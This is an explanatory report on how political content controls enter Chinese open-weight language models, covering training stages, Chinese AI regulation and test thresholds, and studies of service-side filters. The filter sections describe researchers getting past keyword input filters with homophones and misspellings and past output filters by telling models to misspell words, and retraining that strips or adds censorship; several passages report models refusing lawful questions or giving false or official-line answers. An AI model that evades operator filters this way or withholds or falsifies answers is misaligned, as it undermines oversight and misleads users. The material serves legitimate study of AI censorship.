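# Where Political Content Controls Enter the Training of Chinese Open-Weight Language Models

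## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), release large language models that anyone can download and run. These models often decline questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 or the status of Taiwan, or answer them with the Chinese government's position. "Political content control" means any mechanism that makes a system refuse or evade questions on politically sensitive subjects, answer them falsely, or give the official framing. Researchers dispute where that mechanism is located. It could be in software around the company's own chatbot, or in the model itself, in which case some stage of training put it there.

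DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, may well refuse a question about the Tiananmen protests whether a user asks it in DeepSeek's official app or asks a downloaded copy on a rented server. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) reports that early DeepSeek users got the reply "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet", followed by an offer to chat about maths, coding and logic. The paper does not say whether the reply came from the app or a downloaded copy, and the wording does not show which. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer record for the downloaded model. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the model skipped its usual reasoning and replied "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

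The two refusals look alike but show different things. The app shows whether DeepSeek's whole product lets an answer reach the user, and that product includes the model, any hidden instructions, a search tool and any software that can block a reply. The downloaded copy shows how the model behaves without any of DeepSeek's surrounding software. This difference matters in practice because, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out, a restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, while a restriction in the model carries over to every copy and every product built on it.

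Press reports from early 2025 sometimes blur this distinction. Fortune (2025) ran a version of R1 on a laptop and found that it would discuss the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It also gave information about Xi Jinping, which the online R1 would not, but declined to answer when asked whether Xi had done any bad things. However, the laptop version was a different model with eight billion parameters, which DeepSeek had taken from another family and trained to imitate R1. Its answers are therefore weak evidence of what R1 itself does outside the app.

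### How a model is made

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next token. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

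The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to behave as an assistant. Political control can enter even here, through what the developer leaves out of the text or includes in bulk. The developer probably cannot leave out everything objectionable, though. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) judges this effectively impossible because of the scale of the data.

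Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. One form of it, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses much the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of prompts paired with example answers. The model learns to imitate these answers, so if some examples respond to a question about Taiwan with a paragraph on national reunification, the model learns to respond that way too.

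Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes several answers of its own to a prompt, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, set out by DeepSeek-AI (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1*, the score $r_i$ of each answer counts only relative to the other answers in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

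In a hypothetical case, a model writes four answers to a question about a banned protest. Three give the facts and score 0, and the fourth repeats the official line and scores 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the official answer gets $A \approx 1.73$ and each factual one gets about $-0.58$. Training then makes the official answer more likely and the factual ones less likely, even though nobody wrote an example answer for the model to copy.

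Whether scoring can introduce political preferences depends on the method. A rule that checks a maths answer against the known result has no political content. A reward model is a second network that the developer trains to predict whether people would approve of an answer or whether it would meet guidelines. It can carry any preference in its training data.

R1 and similar models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. These steps appear in a reasoning block between special markers. Sometimes the block is empty or ends immediately, which is called thought suppression. A refusal or stock answer often follows.

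Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek made its small R1 models this way, starting from Qwen models and from Llama models by the American company Meta. A student can acquire a teacher's political tendencies without anyone intending it if the sampled outputs include answers to politically sensitive questions. If the outputs are all maths and code, the student may acquire few of these tendencies.

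In practice, developers repeat and interleave these stages. R1's pipeline, for example, alternates fine-tuning with RL. If the developer then publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Outsiders can run the model, inspect it and train it further, but they usually do not get its training data.

The developer can also offer the model through a service and add service filters, which are software that blocks or deletes inputs, outputs or search results without changing the model. Ablove and colleagues observed Chinese chatbots generate part or all of a reply and then replace it with an error message, so something other than the model removed the reply.

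Fine-tuning and RL change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so post-training does not add a separate component that could be removed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the idea of post-training as a filter over a neutral base model among the common errors about such systems. Further training can change the model's behaviour again, but it may alter other things as well.

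### Five ways to withhold an answer

Researchers who measure political control have to decide what counts as an instance of it, and refusals are the easiest to count. In an invented example, soldiers in the port of Sarnovo fired on striking dockworkers in 1994 and killed forty of them. The government maintains that the army restored order. A user asks a model, "What happened to the Sarnovo strikers?"

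| Form of control | Invented reply | How it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | "I cannot discuss this topic." | Openly declines |
| Template answer | "The government has always put the people first, and Sarnovo enjoys lasting prosperity." | States an official position and ignores the question |
| Omission | "The dockworkers struck for eleven days over pay. Work resumed in June." | True as far as it goes, without the shooting |
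| False statement | "The strike ended peacefully and nobody was hurt." | Contradicts the record |
| Official framing | "The army restored order after agitators endangered the port. Forty people died." | Addresses the question, but gives the government's account as settled fact |

A count of refusals includes one case in five. If the developer retrains the model to give the template answer instead of refusing, the refusal rate falls from 20% to zero, but the user still cannot get a straight account of the shooting.

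Something close to this happens with real models. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had human reviewers sort four small models' Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions, 32 from each model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions, and 94% of its answers carried Communist Party framing. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 12% and answered 88% accurately. Ranking the two by refusals would therefore make Qwen look less controlled than GLM. R1 also gives far more template answers than refusals.

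The softer categories are harder to code. Frank's two human raters agreed perfectly on refusals and well on propaganda (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.79), but only moderately on wrong facts (0.54) and least on evasion (0.40). Automated judges flagged evasion two to three times as often as the humans did. The categories also overlap. One answer can adopt the official framing and get a date wrong, so percentages for a single model may add up to more than 100. Studies also define the categories differently. Frank's propaganda label does not separate template answers from official framing, while Naseh and colleagues sort R1's responses mainly into template answers and refusals.

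Refusal counts can also overstate political control, because a model may refuse a question about China for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party and found that o3-mini-high, a model from the American company OpenAI, declined about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. They therefore dropped every prompt that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. Liu and colleagues address the same problem by taking a request for help with lawful political activity and changing only the city names and the word for the government, so that it concerns China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models in their test refused the China version substantially more often, which general caution cannot explain.

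### What each comparison can prove

Once a form of control turns up, the next job is to locate it, and three kinds of comparison do most of that work.

One comparison keeps the weights fixed and changes the deployment. If a model answers on a private server but declines on the company's website, the cause lies outside the weights. Naseh and colleagues found this with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model that hardly ever refused when they ran it themselves but was much stricter on its official site. If both deployments refuse, the weights are enough to produce the refusal, but the website may also have a filter that this comparison cannot detect.

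The method also requires the weights to be the same in both tests, and the laptop test did not meet that condition. Ablove and colleagues tested DeepSeek's website in March 2025, when it was running DeepSeek-V3, so their results are not directly comparable with tests of R1's weights. Smaller differences can also affect the comparison, including hidden instructions, randomness in how the software picks each token, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Even without these problems, the method can show that a behaviour is in the weights but not how training put it there.

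To identify the stage at which a control entered, it is better to compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model from different points in its training. If an earlier checkpoint answers a question and a later one recites a template, the training between them caused the change. This is the most direct evidence about stages that outsiders can get, but it can be inconclusive. A base model does not hold conversations, so researchers have to prompt it differently, and a missing refusal may mean only that the model has not yet learned to refuse anything. Pretraining could also leave a leaning that appears only after fine-tuning has taught the model to give answers. If several stages separate two published checkpoints, researchers cannot tell from the comparison which of them mattered.

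Comparing a Chinese model with an American one is a much weaker test, because the two differ in training data, architecture and alignment choices as well as in the laws that govern their developers. Liu and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion about regulation from such comparisons.

Retraining is the third tool, and it runs in two directions. Researchers can take a controlled model and train it to answer, as the American company Perplexity did when it turned R1 into R1-1776. Success shows that further training can override the behaviour. It does not show which stage installed it, because fine-tuning might equally well override a habit from pretraining or from RL. Nor does it prove that the original model knew the facts, since the new training data may have supplied them. (On that point Rager and Bau have better evidence: they got R1's unmodified weights to recall the protests,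 the demands of the students and workers, and the use of military force.)

Retraining can also add censorship. Naseh and colleagues added a few dozen censored examples about Taiwan to the fine-tuning data of a small Qwen model, which then censored its answers to most new questions on the subject. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples is therefore *sufficient* to produce this kind of control, but the result does not show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba used this method.

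The training data would settle where the political controls enter, but the developers have not published the political part. For example, DeepSeek-AI's account of R1 describes a safety reward model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines". An outsider would need the guidelines and the marked answers themselves to know whether a factual answer about Tiananmen counted as unsafe. Most claims about which stage introduced the controls are therefore inferences from how finished models behave, and some researchers prefer not to make them. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the political differences they measured came from pretraining data, post-training, explicit safety policies or some mixture of these.

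## What Chinese rules require of training data, models and services

The developers' training data are private, but the rules they work under are public, and several apply directly to the stages of training. The main one is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other central government bodies in July 2023. The measures took effect that August, and a technical standard sets numerical requirements for the general duties they impose.

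### The Interim Measures

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources in pretraining and later training, and Article 8 requires them to give data labelers clear rules. Article 14 requires providers that find illegal content to stop and remove it, report it to the regulators, and correct the problem by measures "such as model optimization training".

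Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* (李 and 徐), a lawyers' guide to deploying DeepSeek, cites an earlier regulation under which this category covers forums, chat rooms, livestreams, mini-programs and any other channel for public expression. The April 2023 draft required every provider to apply for an assessment before serving the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

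The authorities explained their reasons for the Measures in an official press Q&A, the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. It lists false information, violations of personal-information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as problems generative AI had brought. It also cites Xi Jinping's instruction to foster innovation while guarding against risk, and gives national security as one aim among several. Critics focus on political control. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Measures as an extension of the system China already used for social media, in which companies do the censoring and the CAC punishes those that fall short. The Measures partly support both accounts, since they cover copyright and privacy as well as subversion.

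### Filing

A company with its own model submits its generative AI filing to the provincial office of the CAC, which forwards it to the national office. The Guangzhou government's guide to the procedure, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, distinguishes this filing from registration, which is for companies whose public service calls a model that someone else has already filed. The algorithm filing is separate, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the two filings together "dual filing".

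Companies file services rather than models, and one model can need more than one algorithm filing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE, which has one filing for the consumer app and website and another for products sold to businesses.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists another 48 for January and February 2026 in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). It also lists 72 more for March and April.

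A company that operates without the right permits can lose its distribution. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect. The store cited existing rules on synthetic media.

### The numbers in the standard

In February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Providers assess themselves against it, or hire someone else to do so, and submit the report when they file. The company's legal representative and others in charge must sign any self-assessment.

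Its successor is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it.

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, such as incitement to subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism and obscenity
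- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information

The main thresholds did not change between the two versions.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
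|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample | Drop the source if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| The training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The training data, by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
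| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 5% rule applies before pretraining starts and counts content as "illegal and unhealthy" if it falls under any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. If a developer samples 1,000 pages of a foreign news site and finds 60 that harm the national image, it has to drop the whole site, including the 940 harmless pages. If it finds 40, it can keep the site and filter out the offending pages. The 2025 standard allows a source to be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset. A large open dataset drawn from millions of sites could therefore pass as a single source even if some of those sites would fail individually, though the developer would still have to filter it.

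TC260-003 also prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies, but that sentence is missing from the requirements of the 2025 version. A companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, covers training data in more detail. When its English translators looked for the final text, only a draft was publicly available in full.

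### A model takes the test

Suppose a developer preparing to file a chatbot tests the model on 1,000 questions from its main bank, and reviewers find at least one of the 31 risks in 83 of the answers. The pass rate is 91.7%, which is enough. The developer then asks 300 questions that the model should refuse, such as a request for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system. The model refuses 288 of them, or 96%, and the minimum is 285. The last 300 are questions it should answer, such as how the National People's Congress works. The model refuses 21 of these, or 7%, and fails the test because the limit is 15.

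To pass, the developer has to get the model to answer at least six more of those questions. The must-answer bank has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The answers also cannot harm the national image, because doing so is one of the 31 risks. Using official language is probably the easiest way to meet both conditions. TC260-003 does not define a refusal, so a template response may well count as an answer. This could help explain why Frank found a Qwen model that refused nothing and gave the Party's framing almost every time, though pretraining data could have the same effect.

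The standard also leaves the developer to decide whether a model should answer or refuse many questions. The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. A plain factual question about Tiananmen in 1989 is not obviously extreme, and history is on the must-answer list, but a nervous developer could easily put the question in the bank of those to refuse.

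As written, the test is lenient about politics. Three of the 31 risks clearly concern political speech: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. Each needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, so a bank of 2,000 could contain as few as 150 on these three risks. A random draw of 1,000 would then include about 75 of them. Since the model may fail 100 questions, it could give a forbidden answer to all 75 and still pass. The refusal test is stricter. With the minimum of 20 questions per risk, about 36 of its 300 questions would be political. The model may answer 15 of the 300, and all 15 could be political.

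Regulators are unlikely to accept such a model, because the CAC does not rely on the written test alone. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, summarising foreign press reports from July 2024, describes CAC auditors visiting ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to review training data and safety processes and examine how the models answered questions about political issues and Xi. Pan and Xu quote a similar account from the Carnegie Endowment, in which the auditors focused strongly on politically sensitive queries. These audits therefore probably put more pressure on companies to control political answers than the published thresholds do.

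### Whether the rules reach released weights

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. This exemption was a change from the draft. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, judge that it greatly reduced the compliance burden at the development stage.

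DeepSeek's app is clearly a service in this sense. So is its programming interface if it is open to the mainland public, because Article 22 includes providers that offer services through such interfaces. Putting weights on a foreign website does not seem to be one. Neither the Measures nor the requirements of either version of the standard mention publishing weights, and on a plain reading a developer that did only this would not have to run a refusal test. Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval of all Chinese language models before release, but Articles 2 and 17 require less than that.

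In 2025 the Standardization Administration of China added a section on on-device services, which is the closest the rules come to covering a model that runs outside its maker's servers. Users must activate such a service through official channels, and the device must carry a security module that checks output against a list of keywords. These requirements suit a phone maker's built-in assistant, but someone who downloads Qwen's weights can run them without the module.

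The duties apply again when a company runs a public service in China built on those weights, because that company is then the provider. TC260-003 required such a company to use a foundation model on file with the authorities, but the 2025 requirements omit this clause. Copyright cases may also be shifting responsibility towards companies that build on open models. Just Security, an American law and policy site, interprets one Chinese ruling as placing more responsibility on companies that modify or commercialise an open model than on a neutral supplier.

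These rules give a developer a commercial reason, though not a legal obligation, to publish weights that already produce acceptable output, since Chinese customers will find them easier to deploy. Publishing the model it already serves in China may also be less work than maintaining a separate version for release.

### Whether a filter could pass the test

Chinese models must pass a refusal test, and parts of the standard suggest that this requires refusals to be in the weights, though they do not prove it. The 90% test applies to "model-generated content", which both the 2024 and 2025 versions define as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards should not improve the score. The 2025 version also gives "safety fine-tuning" as an example of a suitable measure, and calls for fine-tuning and RL to fix problems that emerge in use. It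 moves the duty to refuse from the chapter on services to users to the chapter on the model.

The inference has gaps. The refusal thresholds refer to the model's refusal rate but do not use the defined term for unprocessed output, so a provider might argue that a question blocked by a filter before it reaches the model counts as a refusal. A hidden instruction can also change what the model writes without changing its weights. TC260-003 comes close to recommending this when it requires providers to test users' input to guide the model towards "positive" content. It also accepts a different technical measure if the provider can prove that it is equally effective. The 2025 version puts the 95% and 5% refusal thresholds in an appendix marked "for reference", though the 90% pass rate remains in the main text.

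Even if a company trains its chatbot to refuse, it can publish a different checkpoint. Early evidence suggests that some developers released models with few controls. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu compared Chinese models on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, with their versions on Chinese platforms in early 2024. Her small test used seven political statements and a few open questions. 01.AI's Yi did not appear censored at all on Hugging Face, but she did not test its Chinese service, which may or may not have had a filter. QwQ-32B is a better example because Naseh and colleagues tested it both on and off Alibaba's site.

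Yu herself thinks that filed models probably have two layers of control. She argues that developers have to fine-tune their models to pass and then add keyword filters as extra security. That is plausible as a description of what companies do, but the rules leave more room than this. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that help companies train chatbots for the test, which at least suggests that training is a common route. (It also describes a 2,000-question exam. In the standard, 2,000 is the minimum size of the bank, and the provider has to use only 1,000 of the questions.)

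The CAC's own reports show that it also presses companies on training data and filters. According to Pan and Xu, during the CAC's "Clear and Bright" campaign of April to July 2025, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and tightened its web-crawling standards, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that recognises and blocks sensitive content. The passages that Pan and Xu quote do not mention training a model to refuse.

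Pan and Xu also compare models from before and after the Measures. A version of ChatGLM that predates the Measures refused 10% of 145 political questions in Chinese, while three Chinese models released later refused 32% to 60%. The difference suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but the comparison rests on one early model from one company, and Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

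### Policy since late 2025

Some Chinese officials worry that too much regulation would leave China behind, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), which also reports that the authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months. The translators of the 2025 standard doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so often.

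Open releases have continued in 2026. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and expects different rules for different classes of open-weight model. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Xi's speech that month, which many people took as an endorsement of open source, also called for "security and controllability".

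## Filters around the official apps and interfaces

Chinese companies use both training and separate software to keep forbidden answers from their chatbots' users. The software can stop a conversation at several points. The most detailed record of it comes from Ablove and colleagues, who tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao in March 2025.

### One question and the places it can stop

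Suppose a user types "Who is the leader of China?" into a chatbot with web search switched on. The company's server can check the question before the model or the search tool receives it. If the question passes, the service determines whether to search the web, and it can stop the exchange after the results come back. The model then writes its answer, and the server sends the text to the user's browser piece by piece while an output filter checks it. If the filter flags the text, the browser removes what it has already displayed and shows an error.

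When Ablove and colleagues tested one of their study's questions, Qwen's server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, and the web page then replaced it with a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". DeepSeek's site blocked its own answers in at least four of five attempts in each language, which they attributed to the appearance of Xi's name. Kimi blocked the question at the input when they asked it in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese.

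A company needs to check the model's output as well as the user's input, because a harmless question can lead to a forbidden answer. Checking the output as it streams spares the user from waiting for the whole answer to be finished, but the user sees some of the text before the filter blocks it.

### What the traffic showed

Users often cannot tell from the screen which part of the system refused. On DeepSeek's site, for instance, an input block comes with no warning and looks much like a refusal by the model. The researchers therefore compared the visible replies with the traffic between their own browser and the company's servers, which they decrypted. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and asked all 240 versions five times on each service. A program typed each question into a fresh chat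 and saved the visible reply.

Three of the services label their blocks. DeepSeek ends a blocked reply with the finish reason "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". Kimi has a similar label, and Qwen's error also shows whether the input or the output was blocked. Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no such error, so the researchers inferred blocks, with a little less certainty, from other signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a new subject when the server had sent no answer.

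| Service and model | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Stages with blocks | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Lightning Mode) | 186 | Input (once), before search results, after search results, output | Output, 79% of blocks |
| Kimi (Kimi-1.0) | 117 | Input, after search results, output | Output, 53% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3) | 88 | Input, after search results, output | Output, 62% |
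| Qwen (Qwen-2.5-Max) | 62 | Input, output | Input, 74% |
| Doubao (Doubao) | 14 | Input, output | Input, 89% |

(The paper also gives DeepSeek 143 input blocks. Since 143 is 62% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, that number almost certainly belongs to the output stage.)

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five attempts. Output blocks were less consistent, and only 29 of the 349 output-blocked queries the study counted were blocked every time. Even a non-random filter, such as a fixed list of forbidden words, would catch some answers and miss others, because a model words its answer differently on each attempt.

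The input filters behaved like lists of words. Every question they stopped contained a word or combination of words that triggered the block on its own. The researchers got all of these questions through by altering letters in English or substituting homophones in Chinese. The lists also seem to differ by language. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input in both Chinese scripts, but a largely different set in English. Qwen stopped two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty but usually answered both in Chinese.

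To get past the output filters, the researchers told the models to swap or misspell sensitive words in their answers. The models then gave relevant replies to every blocked question. They could therefore address the subjects, though a relevant reply is not necessarily accurate or free of official framing.

DeepSeek answered without a block 88% of the time when it skipped the search and only 22% of the time when it completed one, but the reason is unclear. Of the 33 exchanges that returned Wikipedia links, 28 ended in a block, so foreign articles may have put forbidden words into its answers. DeepSeek may also have searched mostly on questions that were already the most likely to be blocked. Baidu-Chat showed the opposite pattern, answering 65% of the time after a completed search and 2% when it abandoned one.

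These measurements are still the best public record of where the filters are, although the companies have since replaced the models and changed the services. The researchers also ran checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found the same kinds of blocking, so the filters reached users outside mainland China too.

### What leaks, and what stays hidden

Output filters often hide an answer only after the user's machine has received most of it. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, while Kimi's were shorter. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

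When a filter blocks an answer after a search, the links also remain. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question, DeepSeek 18 and Qwen about 5. Of the 33 most common domains across the services, seven are inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia and the New York Times.

These leaks help locate the controls. If the traffic contains a nearly complete answer about Xi, the model wrote it and something else removed it. An input block gives no such evidence, because the model never receives the question. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at the input, so the study cannot show whether their models would have answered, refused or returned a template response. Testing an official website can therefore understate how much the model itself refuses, because the filter blocks the most sensitive questions before they reach the model.

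### What a paying developer sees

Companies also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's own software send requests to the model. An API has no web page where the company can swap one text for another, so developers usually receive an error code when content is blocked.

Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* states that an automatic layer screens every request and response. The input check covers the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier conversation and the latest question. Blocked requests return the code "data_inspection_failed", with a message that can specify whether the input or the output caused the problem. Alibaba Cloud's *error code* page lists the same code and attributes the block to "Green Net", its name for the inspection system.

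Alibaba Cloud illustrates the code with a request for a plan to rob a bank, so the code does not show that the problem was political. The same page describes an optional, paid guardrail service with separate labels for political figures, political entities and politically sensitive individuals, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Customers can turn off most labels but not certain "red-line" ones. The recommended version is based on Qwen3Guard, a model for classifying unsafe text, so misspelling a word may no longer be enough to get past it.

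Kimi and DeepSeek tell developers less about their filters. Kimi's *Error codes* page lists a "content_filter" error for requests that Kimi considers "high risk", but the same error covers both input and output. A 2024 version of DeepSeek's *create chat completion* page mentions content that its filters have omitted. DeepSeek's *error codes* page from May 2025 lists errors for formatting mistakes, unpaid balances and overloaded servers, but none for risky content.

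Developers can encounter these filters in work unrelated to politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave each of eight models from Chinese providers 2,967 questions about company annual reports. Each request contained a question, such as the company's total revenue, and five passages from the report. The final data included 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts (0.08%). None of the twelve non-Chinese models refused any requests.

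Fifteen of the 18 refusals came from DeepSeek's API, where R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all refused the same five questions about the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai with the error "Content Exists Risk". The company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi. The other three came from Zhipu's GLM 5. Two of those concerned the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong, and the third was a question about the Thai energy company PTT, refused for no apparent reason.

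The rate is low because annual reports rarely mention Chinese politics. But three different DeepSeek models failed on the same five questions with the same error, and the simplest explanation is that a shared filter screened the passages.

Kimi K2.6 gives stronger evidence. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions as high risk: eight about Kweichow Moutai, four about the state-owned Industrial Bank, two about Ralph Lauren and six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Spörer then sent the identical requests through NanoGPT, a reseller, and the model answered all 20. He stored those answers, so the 20 rejections are not among the 18. He says NanoGPT passes requests to the same Moonshot system, so it is unclear why the filter did not block them. NanoGPT might have different settings, or Moonshot might have changed the filter between the two runs.

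The result also makes it less impressive that GLM-4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 refused nothing. Spörer reached all three through resellers, and their makers' own APIs might have blocked the same questions.

Filters can also interrupt an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked an agent running on Kimi K2.5 about the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The agent searched the web, listed the charges and the foreign condemnation, and began to explain the sentence's significance. Its reply stopped after the words "Escalation of", with the message "An unknown error occurred".

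The same thing happened when they asked about Can Rager's research on DeepSeek's refusals. On a second attempt, the English answer stopped mid-sentence, followed by a stock line in Chinese that declined the question and suggested another topic. *Agents of Chaos* attributes this to Moonshot's API, and the abrupt endings resemble the output blocks on Kimi's website. But the evidence is only a few exchanges, and the researchers did not report running the same weights elsewhere. The vague error may have occurred because the agent's own software failed to recognise Kimi's content-filter code.

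### An early case for blaming the cloud

In early 2025, an observer could reasonably think that filters explained nearly all of the censorship. Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, heard Mark Zuckerberg say on Joe Rogan's podcast that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Xi and would deny the events at Tiananmen Square. To check this, Xu asked DeepSeek and Qwen whether anything politically significant had happened in China in 1989 and whether Xi was a good president. He tried both models on his laptop, on their official services and on Nebius, a cloud provider with data centres in Europe.

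| Where the model ran | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's laptop | Answered both | Answered both |
| Official service | Declined both | Answered on 1989, gave an error on Xi |
| Nebius | Refused on 1989, answered on Xi in Chinese in the style of state media | Answered both |

Xu concluded that the control happened in the cloud, and that Western companies could avoid it by running the models themselves. His Qwen results fit this well, but his DeepSeek results do not. Nebius had no obvious reason to block a question about 1989, so the refusal there probably came from the model. The laptop copy was DeepSeek-V2, already a generation behind, so the laptop and cloud tests may not have used the same weights. Xu said the exercise took less than an hour and was not systematic.

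Later tests of downloaded weights showed that Xu's conclusion does not hold in general. R1 still refuses and gives template answers when run without any of DeepSeek's software. Qwen is a less clear case, because Xu counted any substantive answer as uncensored, whether or not it was accurate. By that measure, the small Qwen model in Frank's study would also count as uncensored, despite its Party framing. Xu's account best fits models like QwQ-32B, which was much stricter on Alibaba's site than off it.

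### Signs of a filter

Text that appears and then vanishes, or stops in the middle of a word, is the clearest on-screen sign of a filter outside the model. A model can change direction partway through an answer, but it cannot delete text the server has already sent. For developers, an explicit code such as "content_filter" or "data_inspection_failed" is better evidence, because the server handles a trained refusal like any other answer and should return the usual finish reason.

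The filters on Doubao and Baidu-Chat can insert a refusal that looks like normal text, so the absence of an error is weak evidence that no filter intervened. In the network traffic, however, the whole refusal may arrive at once, whereas a model's answer normally arrives in small pieces.

Repeating a question only partly helps to show whether a filter or the model refused it. Ablove and colleagues also found refusals that the models seemed to have written, which appeared in three of five attempts on average. An input filter would block all five, but an output filter can be as irregular as a model. Fixed wording doesn't reliably indicate a filter either, because the models' own refusals used exactly the same words each time. DeepSeek's site returned one beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" 36 times, and the downloaded R1 uses the same sentence.

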